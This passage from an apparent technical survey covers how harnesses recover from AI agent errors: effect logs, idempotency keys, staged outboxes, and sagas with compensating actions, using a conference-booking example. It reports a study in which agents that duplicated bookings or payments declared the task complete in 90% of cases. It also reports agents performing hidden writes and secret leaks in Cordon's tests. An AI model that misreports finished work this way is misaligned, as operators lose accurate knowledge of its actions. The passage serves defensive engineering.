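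The researchers checked the core of the algorithm in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, and proved the more general results on paper. Decisions took between 0.11 and 53 milliseconds for tasks with 2 to 128 possible results. The guarantee holds only if every tool call passes through the harness and someone has described the workflow, its rules and the links between calls beforehand. That is realistic for a purchasing process that a school uses every week, but much harder for an agent that decides how to organise a conference as it goes along.

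Some frameworks store an agent's history as a log of events and rebuild its state by reading the log from the start. Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, examined 5,540 public logs of this kind and considered all 317,296 points where someone could cut a log and continue on a new branch. The state could be rebuilt at every point. But 11% of the cuts fell between a request to the model and its result, so the agent could not simply continue from there. Another 38% were safe only if the framework reused the recorded result of an earlier call instead of repeating the call. None of the 121 real forks in the logs crossed an external effect, such as a payment or an email, so the logs offer no evidence on whether people fork safely around such effects.

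### When the reply never arrives

An agent can also book twice without a restore. Suppose it sends the request for 4 March and the connection fails before the hotel answers. The agent gets the same timeout whether the hotel made the reservation or never received the request. Engineers call it a lost acknowledgement when the service does the work but its reply goes missing. This matters for recovery because correcting a late error means sending new requests, which can time out in the same way, and because a log can't contain an outcome that never reached the harness.

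*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 workflows, running each in pairs, once normally and once with the reply dropped after the service had done the work. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When an agent completed the normal run, it also completed the dropped-reply run in 46.7% of cases. When the recovery method was to repeat the failed call up to three times, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate.

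Idempotency keys helped only where the service supported them. The researchers attached keys to every request that changed something, but only three of the 12 services recognised them. On those three, recovery was complete, with no duplicates. On five workflows with no protection, all 400 trials produced a duplicate. Across all 12, keys raised recovery from 42.8% to 53.5%, but there were too few workflows to establish that the difference was real.

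The main study used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. An extension with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 had similar results, with 79.2% success in normal runs and 21.5% recovery under repeated calls. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services accept keys, recovery with these models rose to 97.2% and the duplicates disappeared.

Checking what had already happened before retrying also helped. On four multi-part workflows, it recovered 75% of the runs in which the service had finished the work, against 43% for repeating the call. When the failure came partway through the work, checking first succeeded in 26% of cases and repeating the call never did. Checking doesn't help much if the agent has no way to finish or undo partial work.

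### What frontier models do

*UndoBench* used a fixed recovery method for retries, whereas Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, left retry decisions to the models. The test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and keeps its own ledger of what happened. Li tested nine models in 25,930 attempts with various faults.

When a reply went missing after the service had done the work, the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. They looked up the result before trying again. When the request was still in transit at the timeout and took effect later, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing, and sent the request again before the original arrived. When the network delivered one request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs,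 since the agent saw an ordinary success and had no reason to check.

Li proves that checking cannot solve the problem of a request still in transit if the service doesn't accept idempotency keys. The proof compares two situations that both begin with a timeout. In the first, the request has been lost, while in the second it will take effect after a long delay. Until it does, every lookup gives the same answer in both situations, so the agent must behave the same way in both. An agent that always finishes the task in the first situation must at some point resend the request. It will then also resend it in the second, and if the delay is long enough, the original takes effect too and the service acts twice.

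Waiting out the delay works if the service states a maximum, but few services do. Li tried delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours. Waiting an hour before looking gave the right result in 84% of runs and took about 50 simulated minutes per task. When the harness attached keys automatically, the result was right in 94% of runs and a task took 1.5 minutes.

The table shows how often four models, three of them frontier models, duplicated an action before and after Li changed the services to accept a key with every request.

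| What happened to the request | Keys accepted by few services | Keys accepted by all |
|---|---|---|
| Done, but no reply | 9% | 4% |
| Done, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Still in transit at the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch done at the timeout | 25% | 0% |
| Delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents used the keys in 98% of runs without being told to. Nearly all the remaining duplicates in the delayed cases came from agents that had sent the first request without a key. In two runs, the agent changed the key when it retried, for instance by adding "-retry1" to it, and both runs ended in a duplicate. None of the 432 retries with the original key caused one. These agents still had their earlier request in the context. A restored agent doesn't, so it would presumably change the key far more often unless the harness stored the key.

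Li also found that when the harness silently retried failed calls before the model learned of the failure, the share of runs with exactly the right effects fell from 72% to 50%. Telling GPT-6 Sol that a safeguard would check before any retry made the model less careful. It asked the human operator for help less often, and its duplicate rate for requests in transit rose from 50% to 71%. Agents made fewer duplicates with services that offered no way to look up past actions (13%) than with services that did (28% to 31%), because they usually asked the operator instead of relying on a lookup that might be out of date. Li's simulated operator always knew the truth, but a real one may not.

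Agents also rarely reported the damage. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent declared the task complete.

### Logging, querying, and then replaying or forking

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, has built a harness with most of what these findings call for. Before any external call, it durably records what it is about to do. If it crashes before it can confirm the result, it marks the outcome as unknown when it restarts. It may ask the service for a receipt, if the service supports that, but it never assumes that the call failed and never sends it again blindly. Combined with replay-or-fork, this gives a procedure that most harnesses could follow:

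1. Before a request leaves, the harness writes its purpose, exact content and key to the effect log.
2. When the reply arrives, the harness adds it to the entry. If no reply arrives, it marks the outcome as unknown, not as failed.
3. After a timeout or a restore, the harness settles every unknown entry before the agent does anything else outside. It looks the action up at the service, allowing for any delay before recent changes appear there.
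4. If the lookup finds nothing and the service accepts keys, the harness sends the stored request again with its original key, provided the service still remembers the key. Otherwise it asks a person.
5. When the agent proposes a new action, the harness compares it with the log. If the purpose and content match an entry, the harness returns the recorded reply. If they differ, it sends the request under a new key, on an openly declared new branch, and puts the earlier entry in the agent's context.

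The fourth step has a time limit. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells clients to retry an unresolved payment only within the first 24 hours, with the same key and details. After that, they should not retry with either the old key or a new one until they have established what happened, if necessary by contacting Stripe support. Stripe also advises clients to attach their own identifier to whatever they create, so that they can find it later even if they never received a reply.

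In the conference example, when the agent is restored to step 7, the log would contain the reservation for 3 April, the deposit and the 200 emails. When the agent asks for rooms on 4 March, the harness finds the earlier reservation, notes the different date and sends the request as a new branch, with the committee's reference in the booking. The entry for 3 April stays open until someone has dealt with it. If the new request times out, the harness searches the hotel's bookings for that reference. If it finds the reservation, it records the confirmation and passes it to the agent. If it finds nothing and the hotel doesn't accept idempotency keys, someone on the committee should telephone the hotel before the agent tries again.

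## Holding actions back until they have been checked

An effect log can stop the conference agent from booking the hotel twice, but it can't undo the booking for 3 April or recall the 200 emails. If the harness had queued those actions until step 45, there would have been nothing to undo. Engineers have long delayed output from computers that might crash, and some agent harnesses now do something similar. The method works better against crashes than against misread dates, because with crashes there is a clear test for when output is safe to release.

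### The output commit problem

Classical recovery theory calls everything that can't roll back "the outside world". Elnozahy and colleagues model it as a special process that never fails and takes no part in recovery. Before a system sends this process a message, it must ensure that it can recover the state from which it sent the message, whatever fails afterwards. They credit this requirement, the output commit problem, to a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini.

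Suppose a program picks heads or tails at random, prints "heads" and crashes. If it restarts from a checkpoint taken before the pick, it may print "tails", and no correct run prints both. The program can avoid this by saving its pick before printing. After a crash, it reads the saved pick and continues with "heads".

This is harder when several computers exchange messages, because one computer's output may depend on something another has not yet saved. Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, describes a method that lets the computers keep working while they log their messages in the background, and delays only the output that leaves the system. Each computer tracks which messages its state depends on and how much every computer has logged. In the patent's example, computer B has a result to print that depends on a message computer A sent while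 processing its sixth input. B has logged the message, but A has not yet logged that input, so B waits. If A crashes and loses the input, B discards the result before anyone sees it.

Gray (1981) reached a similar rule for databases in *The Transaction Concept*. A transaction is a group of actions that either all take effect or all leave no trace. Gray calls an action "real" if nobody can undo it, such as paying out cash or moving an aeroplane's wing flaps. A database should write a real action to its log and carry it out only when the transaction commits, which is when its results become permanent. Each deferred action has a number, so that a restart doesn't carry it out twice.

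### A recoverable state can still be wrong

Strom and Yemini's method assumes that a restored program will do the same thing again when given the same inputs, so logging can recover from a crash but cannot correct a misread date. If the conference agent misreads the date and crashes just after booking the hotel, a complete log restores a record that matches the hotel's reservation. Recovery has succeeded by the classical standard, but both records have the wrong date.

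To survive a crash, a program must save every unpredictable choice that led to a visible output before it shows that output. To survive an error, it must not save once failure is inevitable, because a restart from that save would fail again. A program can't follow both rules if it shows output after an error has entered but before anything exposes the error.

Researchers measured how often ordinary software saves its state too late to recover from a bug. They planted bugs in the Unix text editor nvi and the database Postgres, saved each program's state just before any visible output, and collected about 50 crashes for each type of bug. In about 35% of the crashes, the last save came after the bug had taken effect, and recovery failed. Even with a good save, a restart can only avoid bugs that depend on chance events such as timing, because the rest recur every time. Studies of bug reports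 for Apache, GNOME and MySQL had found that only 5% to 15% of bugs depended on chance. If recovery works for at most 65% of that 15%, it works for at most about 10% of all crashes.

The remaining 90% is a rough estimate, since it combines crashes in two programs with the mix of bugs in three others. Faults in the operating system did less harm, because the machine often stopped before they reached the program's data. The editor failed to recover from 15% of the resulting crashes and the database from 3%.

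The conflict between the rules also applies to agents, but the 90% figure does not. An agent's choices are less repeatable than a program's, so an agent might read "03/04" correctly the second time. But the researchers assumed that a faulty program would crash before it showed wrong output, and excluded the 7% to 9% of runs in which it produced wrong output without crashing, which are the runs that matter most for agents.

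Keeping old checkpoints helps only partly, because returning to step 7 erases the record of the hotel booking, which breaks the rule for surviving crashes. The conflict disappears only if no action takes effect outside the system between when an error begins and when it is found. In the conference run, the agent made the booking, paid the deposit and sent the emails in that period.

### Staging

An agent can do a lot of work before any of it takes effect outside. The usual design has four parts:

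1. The agent changes a private copy of its files, and its later steps read from that copy.
2. When the agent tries to send a message or make a payment, the harness puts the request in a queue, often called an outbox.
3. At a suitable point, a program, a model or a person checks the changed files and queued requests together.
4. If the check passes, the harness copies the changes to the real files and releases the requests. If it fails, the harness discards both.

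GoEX, an earlier design that Patil and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts the check after the action. A person judges the result, with an undo available and limits on how much damage an action can do. Patil and colleagues argued that a result is easier to judge than a proposed action. Staging keeps some of this advantage for files, because the reviewer can open the finished spreadsheet before it replaces the real one, but staging can't show how attendees will react to an email.

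*Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea of a database transaction to an agent's whole task. A task commits only if its result meets the conditions set for it and breaks none of the rules that must always hold. Otherwise the system rolls back or compensates for the intermediate effects. In the paper's example, a data analysis agent repeatedly explores, acts and validates, and each cycle passes on its effects only after validation. The paper aims for the four ACID properties of database transactions, which mean that changes happen completely or not at all, respect the rules, don't interfere with other work in progress, and persist.

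### Checking a whole task with Cordon

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a full version of this design, described in *Cordon*. They mainly argue that checking each action separately misses errors that arise from a combination of actions. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and drafts a message to a team's chat channel. Each step is routine, but together they may publish the key.

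Cordon sits where the harness passes the agent's requests to its tools. It gives each result an identifier and records which later results, files and messages drew on it. If the agent summarises logs that contain a key, the summary is therefore linked to those logs even if it doesn't repeat the key exactly. Commands run in a temporary copy of the project with the network blocked by default, and Cordon turns any files they change into proposed changes. Messages wait in an outbox, where each entry holds the message, its destination, its links to earlier results, the permission it needs, an idempotency key and its release status.

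When the task is ready, Cordon checks everything against a set of rules. For example, no path may lead from a secret to an unauthorised destination, and untrusted text may not justify a change to a sensitive file. If an action needs a person's approval, that approval covers only that action and one destination, for a limited time. Before it releases anything, Cordon lists the changes and messages to commit. After a crash, it uses the list to finish or reverse the file changes. It resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

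Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, including hidden writes to sensitive files, leaks of secrets and mass deletions. Without protection, the agent broke the rules in all 45. Imitations of existing defences, such as prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 in advance, noticed five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In one case, a helper command that looked routine added a line to the settings for remote logins. Cordon caught it because the command had run on the copy, where the change was visible.

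The perfect score is partly due to the test's design. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, and they adapted the rival defences themselves. All the runs used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An email with the wrong date would not break any of the rules, since it contains no secret and goes to the people the committee named.

The effect on running time depended on what happened to risky actions:

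| How approvals were handled | Average time per task | Tokens used in all 45 workflows |
|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.6 s | 1.89 million |
| Cordon, all approved | 31.4 s | 1.36 million |
| Cordon, some approved | 31.1 s | 1.45 million |
| Cordon, risky ones rejected | 23.6 s | 1.42 million |

Cordon used fewer tokens mostly because it cut risky runs short, so it would probably not save as many on harmless tasks. Excluding the wait for approval, Cordon's own checks and records took 22% to 23% of the running time. It had little effect on the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks. With Cordon, the agent completed 90.0% of a subset of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, compared with 87.5% without it. The agent completed all of a subset of Terminal-Bench with or without Cordon.

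Staging also makes local rollback simple because the harness just discards the copy. In 15 trials with planned mistakes, Cordon took a median of 4 milliseconds to roll back, and the agent could continue correctly every time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences in the files and failed all 15 trials. Git's reset followed by a clean-up passed 12 trials and failed where the agent had changed a file's permissions in ways that Git doesn't restore.

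Cordon has to copy the project before each command, so commands start more slowly in large projects. It also can't stage changes it can't observe, so if a plug-in tries to change something through a channel that Cordon doesn't control, Cordon either blocks the change or records that an action has escaped.

More basically, no check of this kind can reliably identify which actions to release if a harmful run and a valid one look identical to it, as Chen and colleagues point out. Until step 45, a checker with no information about how the committee writes dates is in this position, so it has to approve 3 April for every committee or for none.

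### Waiting for earlier work with Atomix

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different question, whether earlier work could still affect an action that is ready to go. This matters when several agents, or several attempts by one agent, run at the same time. Suppose three copies of an agent plan a trip, and only the best plan should be booked. If the first copy to finish books its plan immediately, another copy may produce a better one a moment later.

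Atomix gives each group of actions a number, called its epoch, that places it in order. For each resource, such as a file or an airline's booking service, it keeps a marker called the frontier, which shows how far earlier work has finished. A group commits only when

frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it uses

where e is the group's epoch. If agent A has epoch 5 and agent B has epoch 6, and both want to edit the same spreadsheet, B has to wait until A has finished. If they use different files, neither waits.

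Atomix delays local changes until the commit. The agent has to call many outside services immediately because it needs their prices or availability, so Atomix records these calls and compensates for them if the group fails. For actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending email, it requires a separate gate, for instance a person's approval.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the system on 30 browser tasks from WebArena, 30 desktop tasks from OSWorld, and 30 tasks from τ-bench. They gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing.

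| What the harness did | WebArena | OSWorld | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix, with retries | 57.2% | 37.0% | 53.5% |
| Restored a snapshot and retried | 53.2% | 37.1% | 41.0% |
| Compensated but did not retry | 7.8% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Nothing | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the gain came from retrying. In a separate simulation, a version with retries and compensation but no frontier rule succeeded in 93% of tasks, compared with 90% for the full system. The frontier rule improved safety. When agents made three attempts in parallel, Atomix left no stray files from the abandoned attempts, while the alternatives left 40 across 20 tasks. When several agents changed the same data at once, the final state was always correct with the frontier rule and never without it.

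A separate email test used 600 runs per method, with two messages to send in each run. Without protection, all 1,200 messages went out unchecked. With snapshots and retries, 1,351 went out, because the harness sent 151 of them twice. With Atomix, every message that went out had passed the gate. Atomix added about 7 microseconds to each step, which is negligible next to a tool call of a tenth of a second or more.

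Every planted fault either raised an error or lost a reply, so these results concern failures that are evident when they happen. A frontier records that earlier work has finished. The conference agent's earlier work had finished by step 30, so a frontier would have allowed the 200 emails. Only the approval gate could have stopped them, and only if the approver noticed the date. The prototype also loses its list of completed actions if it crashes, and an agent that hangs can block everyone else who needs the same resource until someone intervenes.

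### How long to hold an action

If no check can recognise an error, the harness can still delay the action in case something else exposes the error. The right delay depends on how quickly errors surface.

The exponential distribution used earlier to decide how much history to keep also gives the length of the wait. With a mean latency of m steps, an error stays hidden for another h steps with probability exp(−h/m), so it has a 90% chance of surfacing first when

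h = m · ln 10 ≈ 2.3m

The harness should hold the action for 23 steps if the mean is 10 steps, and for 41 steps if the mean is the 18 that Wang and colleagues found.

With the heavy-tailed distribution from the earlier calculation, how much longer an error is likely to stay hidden depends strongly on how long it has already been hidden, unlike with an exponential distribution, which is memoryless.

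| Distribution of detection latency, mean 10 steps | 50% chance it surfaces first | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7 steps | 23 steps | 46 steps |
| Heavy tail, new error | 4 steps | 22 steps | 90 steps |
| Heavy tail, error already hidden for 22 steps | 13 steps | 69 steps | 288 steps |

The last row applies to the emails because the misreading was already 22 steps old when the agent was ready to send them at step 30. If latencies have a heavy tail, holding the emails for 23 steps would leave only about a 66% chance of the error surfacing before they were sent.

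Waiting also has a cost. Let p be the chance that a hidden error affects the action, H the harm if it goes out wrong, and w the cost of each step of delay. If an error that surfaces during the wait causes no harm, the expected total cost of holding for h steps is

p · H · exp(−h/m) + w · h

and it is smallest when h = m · ln(pH / (wm)). If pH is less than wm, the harness should release the action at once.

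For example, suppose the mean latency is 10 steps, the chance of error is 5%, and each step of delay does one unit of harm. If a wrong email to 200 people does 2,000 units of harm, the best wait is 10 · ln 10, or 23 steps. If a wrong booking does 200 units of harm, the best wait is zero, because the expected harm of 10 units is no more than the harm done by waiting for the mean latency. These harms are invented, and in practice few organisations could put numbers on them. But the formula shows that the best wait grows slowly, since ten times as much harm justifies only 23 more steps.

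The calculation counts steps, but a step exposes an error only if it brings new information. Twenty-three steps spent formatting a programme would probably reveal nothing about the date. Only outsiders can notice some errors, and when they do so doesn't depend on how many steps the agent has taken, so for those errors a harness should measure the wait in hours or days. If the agent finishes its task before the wait is over, there will be no further steps to expose an error, so the harness needs a final check.

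### When waiting gets in the way

The conference agent can't plan much around a hotel it hasn't booked. It needs the confirmation before it can tell attendees where to stay, and the hotel may require a deposit before it guarantees the rooms. If the harness holds the booking, the deposit and the email for 23 steps each, one after another, the delays add up to 69 steps, which is more than the agent's entire run before the venue replies.

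Gray's example of this problem is a travel agent who negotiates with airlines, car-hire firms and hotels for one customer. The customer sees a single transaction, but each company completes its own part straight away, and the travel agent can't cancel a completed part alone. The travel agent also can't hold everything until the end, because the later negotiations depend on the earlier answers.

Some services offer a way round this by accepting requests provisionally. In Strom and Yemini's patent, the system may send an uncommitted message to a database that can handle it. The database does the work and waits for a final signal to commit or abort. An abort wastes the work, but nothing has to be corrected. A hotel that lets a customer reserve rooms for 48 hours without payment works in much the same way. The agent gets its answer, and the committee has two days to find the mistake.

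Holding actions back can also delay the discovery of an error. The venue's message at step 45 was a reply, so someone must have written to the venue first. If the agent did, and the harness had held its question with its other actions, the venue would not have replied and the wrong date would have stayed hidden. A harness should therefore release harmless questions early, especially those that go to someone with independent knowledge.

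The world may also change while an action waits. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) study this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using agents that operate computer infrastructure. In one of their examples, an agent reads in a record that a copy of some data has passed its tests, and plans to put the copy into use. The record then changes before the agent acts. The plan is still safe if an auditor has only added a note, but not if the data has since failed a test. A harness that only checks whether the record has changed would stop the agent in both cases.

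The harness should recheck the conditions the hotel booking relied on, such as whether 40 rooms are still free at the agreed price. It should not cancel over an irrelevant change, such as a new photograph on the hotel's website. If the rooms have sold out, the committee has lost its hotel because of the wait, and the formula for h should include that harm in w.

### Holding the 200 emails

The four outward actions in the conference run call for different treatment:

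| Action | Does later work need the reply? | What the harness could do |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the venue | Yes, and it may expose an error | Send it immediately |
| Hotel booking, step 20 | Yes | Ask for a provisional reservation |
| Deposit, step 24 | Only if the hotel requires it | Hold it until the reservation is about to lapse |
| Email to attendees, step 30 | No | Hold it and seek confirmation of the date |

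The emails are the easiest to hold because no later step needs an answer to them, attendees lose little by hearing the news somewhat later, and a wrong date would do a lot of harm. At step 30 the harness puts all 200 in the outbox, with a release due at step 53. The venue's reply arrives at step 45, and the harness has to find what depended on the old date. Ding and colleagues recommend that every side effect keep a link to the records that justified it. With such links, the harness can trace the queued emails to the memory note from step 10 and remove them before any are sent. The agent then writes new ones for 4 March.

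The wait worked here only because the venue happened to write within 23 steps. The harness could make the error easier to notice by sending one copy of the email to a committee member at step 30 and holding the other 199 until that person replies. Someone who knows when the conference is will probably spot "3 April" in the first line, but might never see the date when approving a request to "send 200 emails".

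## Compensating actions and sagas

If the harness did not hold back the conference agent's actions, then at step 45 the hotel has a reservation for 3 April and a deposit, and restoring the agent's own state changes neither. Someone has to offset them with new actions, such as a cancellation and a refund. Gray calls these compensating transactions and gives the example of a company that underpaid an employee and runs another transaction to pay the missing sum. The first payment stays in the records, and the two add up to the right amount.

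A single underpayment is easy to correct, but a long task leaves many completed actions, some of which depend on others. Database researchers devised the saga to track which actions to offset and in what order.

### How a saga works

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses a performance problem with long database transactions. A database usually locks the records a transaction uses until the transaction ends, so one that takes hours can make others that need those records wait for hours. Long transactions also cause more deadlocks, in which transactions wait for records that the others have locked. In one analysis the paper cites, the frequency of deadlocks grew with the fourth power of the number of records a transaction used.

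Their solution splits the long transaction into shorter ones, T₁ to Tₙ. Each part commits and releases its locks as soon as it finishes. Each part except the last comes with a compensating transaction, so C₁ offsets T₁, C₂ offsets T₂ and so on. The system guarantees that one of two things happens. Either every part succeeds:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or only the first j parts succeed, where j is less than n, and the system offsets them in reverse order:

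T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The last part needs no compensation, because the saga is complete once it commits.

The conference agent's external actions could form a saga of three parts. T₁ reserves 40 rooms, T₂ pays the deposit and T₃ emails the attendees. If the bank rejects the payment, the system runs C₁ to cancel the reservation. If the deposit goes through but the mail server rejects the emails, the system runs C₂ to recover the deposit and then C₁.

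A compensation offsets what an action meant and doesn't put the old data back. Garcia-Molina and Salem explain this with airline seats, and the same holds for hotel rooms. Suppose the hotel has 100 free rooms, the agent reserves 40 and another group then reserves five:

| Event | Free rooms if cancelling restores the old number | Free rooms if cancelling adds 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
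| Agent reserves 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Another group reserves 5 | 55 | 55 |
| Agent cancels | 100 | 95 |

Only 95 is right, because the other group still has its five rooms.

The system may have to run a compensation long after the original action, possibly after a crash. When each part of the saga ends, the system therefore logs the name of its compensation and the details the compensation will need, such as the hotel's confirmation number. The compensation's code must also survive, because a saga needs the program that cancels a booking, whereas a database can reverse an unfinished transaction using only the old values in its log. An agent faces a similar problem if its harness has since removed the cancellation tool or its login to the hotel's site has expired.

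### Going back or finishing

When something interrupts a saga, the system can recover backward, by running compensations, or forward, by running the parts that are still missing. It can also combine the two if it saved the program's state along the way. Garcia-Molina and Salem give this sequence as an example:

T₁, T₂, C₂, T₂, T₃, T₄, T₅, C₅, C₄, T₄, T₅, T₆

The system had saved its state after T₁ and crashed after T₂, so it compensated for T₂ and ran it again. It then failed after T₅, compensated for T₅ and T₄, and continued from T₄ to the end.

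If the system saves its state before every part and no program may abandon a saga, it never needs a compensation. After a crash, it repeats the interrupted part. This method suits a bank that calculates interest on every account, but it works only if every part eventually succeeds when repeated enough times.

Other sagas contain a step that nobody can compensate for, such as the paper's example of a transaction that fires a missile. Engineers often call this step the pivot, and once it commits, the saga can only go forward. It makes sense to put every step that can be compensated for before the pivot, and only steps that will succeed if retried after it.

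In the conference saga, the email is the closest thing to a pivot, since the committee can correct it but not recall it. Reserving the rooms first is therefore the right order. If the agent had emailed the 200 attendees first and then found the hotel full, they would have been directed to a hotel with no rooms for them. The order doesn't help with a misread date, though, because every step before the email still succeeds and nothing reveals the error before the saga passes its pivot.

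### What other people see, and when a compensation is sound

Each part of a saga commits as soon as it finishes, so other people can see and use its results before the whole saga is done. Ordinary database transactions prevent this through a property called isolation, which sagas give up. Suppose a saga takes money from one account in T₁ and pays it into another in T₃. An auditor who adds up the accounts between these two steps will find money missing. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest recording the amount in a table of money in transit, which the auditor must know to include. The conference agent could do something similar by writing "date not yet confirmed by the venue" beside the hotel booking in the shared spreadsheet, so that a committee member would know to wait before writing to a sponsor.

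Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, asked what makes a compensation correct. Their basic condition covers the simplest case, in which C runs immediately after T. If each transaction is a function that turns one state of the database into another, the two together must change nothing:

C(T(S)) = S for every state S

Other work usually runs between T and its compensation C. Even and Spelt's *Compensation methods to support generic graph editing* describes a rule for that case from a later system called CoAct. The rule allows the compensation only if each operation that ran after T could have run before T with the same result. Suppose the history is T, A, B, C, where A and B are other people's operations. If A could have run before T, the history is equivalent to A, T, B, C, and if B could have too, it is equivalent to A, B, T,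 C, though nothing is actually reordered. Since T followed by C changes nothing, the final state is the one that A and B would have produced if T had never happened.

The condition fails easily. A group that reserves five rooms out of 100 meets it, because the group could equally have booked before the agent. But if the hotel had only 42 rooms, the agent's booking would have left two, and the hotel would have turned the group away. Cancelling the agent's booking would free the rooms but wouldn't bring the group back. The email at step 30 also fails the condition, because an attendee who bought a train ticket for 3 April in response to it would not have bought the ticket before the email was sent.

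The simplest case can still go wrong in the code. Even and Spelt used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to test undo functions for a system in which several authors edit linked documents. One function added a link to a set. If the link was already there, the function changed nothing, but a careless undo would still delete the link, which an earlier operation had created. Their version records whether it added the link, and the undo deletes the link only if it did. Agents' tools can have the same problem. If a committee member has already reserved rooms and the booking tool returns that reservation instead of making a new one, a later undo would cancel the member's booking.

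### What a late discovery changes

After a crash, the saga software reads its log and treats any saga with both a beginning and an end record as complete, so it takes no action on it. The conference saga ended at step 30, when the last email went out. At step 45, the software therefore has nothing to recover, and the guarantee has been kept because every part of the saga succeeded.

The committee needs a new task that starts from the old saga's log. This is possible only if the harness kept the log, with its confirmation numbers, after the saga ended. The harness should also have stored a way to offset the last part. This was unnecessary in the original design, but an error found late can make any part wrong, including the last.

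Delay can also make a stored compensation out of date. If the hotel's week of free cancellation has ended by step 45, the compensation stored at step 24 will be based on a refund that the hotel no longer owes. The harness should check the terms again before running it.

The planner is another weak point, because the model that chooses the compensations may be the one that made the mistake. If it still has the conference down for 3 April, it may decide that the venue is wrong and ask the venue to move its booking. A model can also lose track of what it has already done. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, asked several models to revise a schedule for friends travelling to a wedding. Pat had reached the airport at 12:40, and at 1:00 an accident nearby tripled travel times. DeepSeek R1's revised schedule had Pat setting off for the airport at 1:05, though Pat was already there. Chang and Geng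 ran these tests in March 2025, so current models probably make this mistake less often, but it would be serious here because an agent that has lost track of a booking will not cancel it.

### Offsetting the hotel booking and the deposit

Suppose the agent reserves the rooms and pays a $1,000 deposit on 12 January. The hotel refunds the whole deposit for cancellations within seven days of booking and half of it after that. It will move a booking to another date for $150 if it has enough rooms. The venue's reply arrives on 21 January, nine days after the booking.

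| Remedy | What happens to the deposit | What the committee loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel by 19 January and book again | $1,000 back, then a new deposit | Nothing |
| Cancel on 21 January and book again | $500 back, then a new deposit | $500 |
| Move the booking on 21 January | It carries over to 4 March | $150 |
| Do nothing | The hotel keeps it | At least $1,000, with no rooms on 4 March |

Software following the saga rules would use the second remedy, because it can only offset the earlier steps and run them again. Moving the booking, a form of forward recovery, costs $350 less. The agent has to ask about a move before cancelling, because a cancelled booking can't be moved.

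Compensating in reverse order causes a further problem. It puts the refund (C₂) before the cancellation (C₁), but a hotel refunds a deposit because the customer has cancelled, so one cancellation request offsets both the booking and the deposit. A harness that treats them separately would first ask for the deposit back while the booking is still active, and might later ask for the same money twice.

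For the emails, reverse order is right, because attendees keep buying tickets for the wrong day until they hear otherwise. The correction can't confirm the hotel yet, however, so it should give the date and promise the rest later. A reasonable sequence would be:

1. A committee member confirms that the conference is on 4 March.
2. The agent emails the new date to all 200 attendees and tells them that hotel details will follow.
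3. It looks up the reservation, the deposit and the current cancellation terms on the hotel's own system.
4. It asks whether the hotel has 40 rooms on 4 March and what it charges to move the booking.
5. The committee approves the $150.
6. The agent moves the booking, and the harness records the new confirmation and the fee in the effect log.
7. The agent sends the hotel details.

If the hotel is full on 4 March, the committee has to cancel, lose $500 and book elsewhere. Under Korth and colleagues' basic condition, neither cancelling nor rebooking is a correct compensation, since the committee's account doesn't return to its earlier balance. In practice people accept less. The computer scientist Hoare, in *Compensable transactions*, counts apologies and penalty payments as ways to compensate. Whether a remedy is acceptable is partly a legal question, and a University of Washington course slide,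 *Compensating Transactions*, refers students to contract law. For the hotel, the cancellation terms mostly answer that question, so an agent that books something should save those terms with the confirmation.

### Recording what depends on what

SagaLLM, the system that Chang and Geng built, applies the saga to groups of agents. Their main illustration is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne:

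1. A model drafts an itinerary, and the user approves it.
2. The software turns it into five bookings, each with a cancellation: a flight out, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and a flight back.
3. As it makes the bookings, it records their inputs and results, the reasons for each decision, and what a cancellation would need, such as confirmation numbers and deadlines.
4. It also keeps a graph of which bookings depend on which others and under what conditions.
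5. If a booking fails, it follows the graph to find the bookings to cancel, then plans the affected part of the trip again.

Separate agents with short contexts check the work, because a model is a poor judge of its own output. If an error is found late, the graph would help in the same way as the dependency records described earlier. The recorded reasons would also help if the agent had written that it took "03/04" to mean 3 April.

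Chang and Geng's experiments used four planning problems, the wedding and a family dinner, each with and without a disruption. They did not test any of this on bookings. They compared schedules one at a time and gave no success rates. The results support keeping a record of past actions outside the model's context, but give little evidence about whether SagaLLM would cancel the right hotel booking.

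### Offsetting actions automatically after a failure

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, argue that the agent shouldn't have to plan its own recovery. Their system, RAC, adds a layer of ordinary software to an existing agent framework:

1. It logs every tool call before the call runs and again when it finishes.
2. If a call fails and the cause looks temporary, it waits and tries again.
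3. If that doesn't work, it asks a model for an alternative tool.
4. If that fails too, it reads the log from the newest action to the oldest and offsets each one.
5. It adds a summary of what happened to the agent's context, and the agent continues from there.

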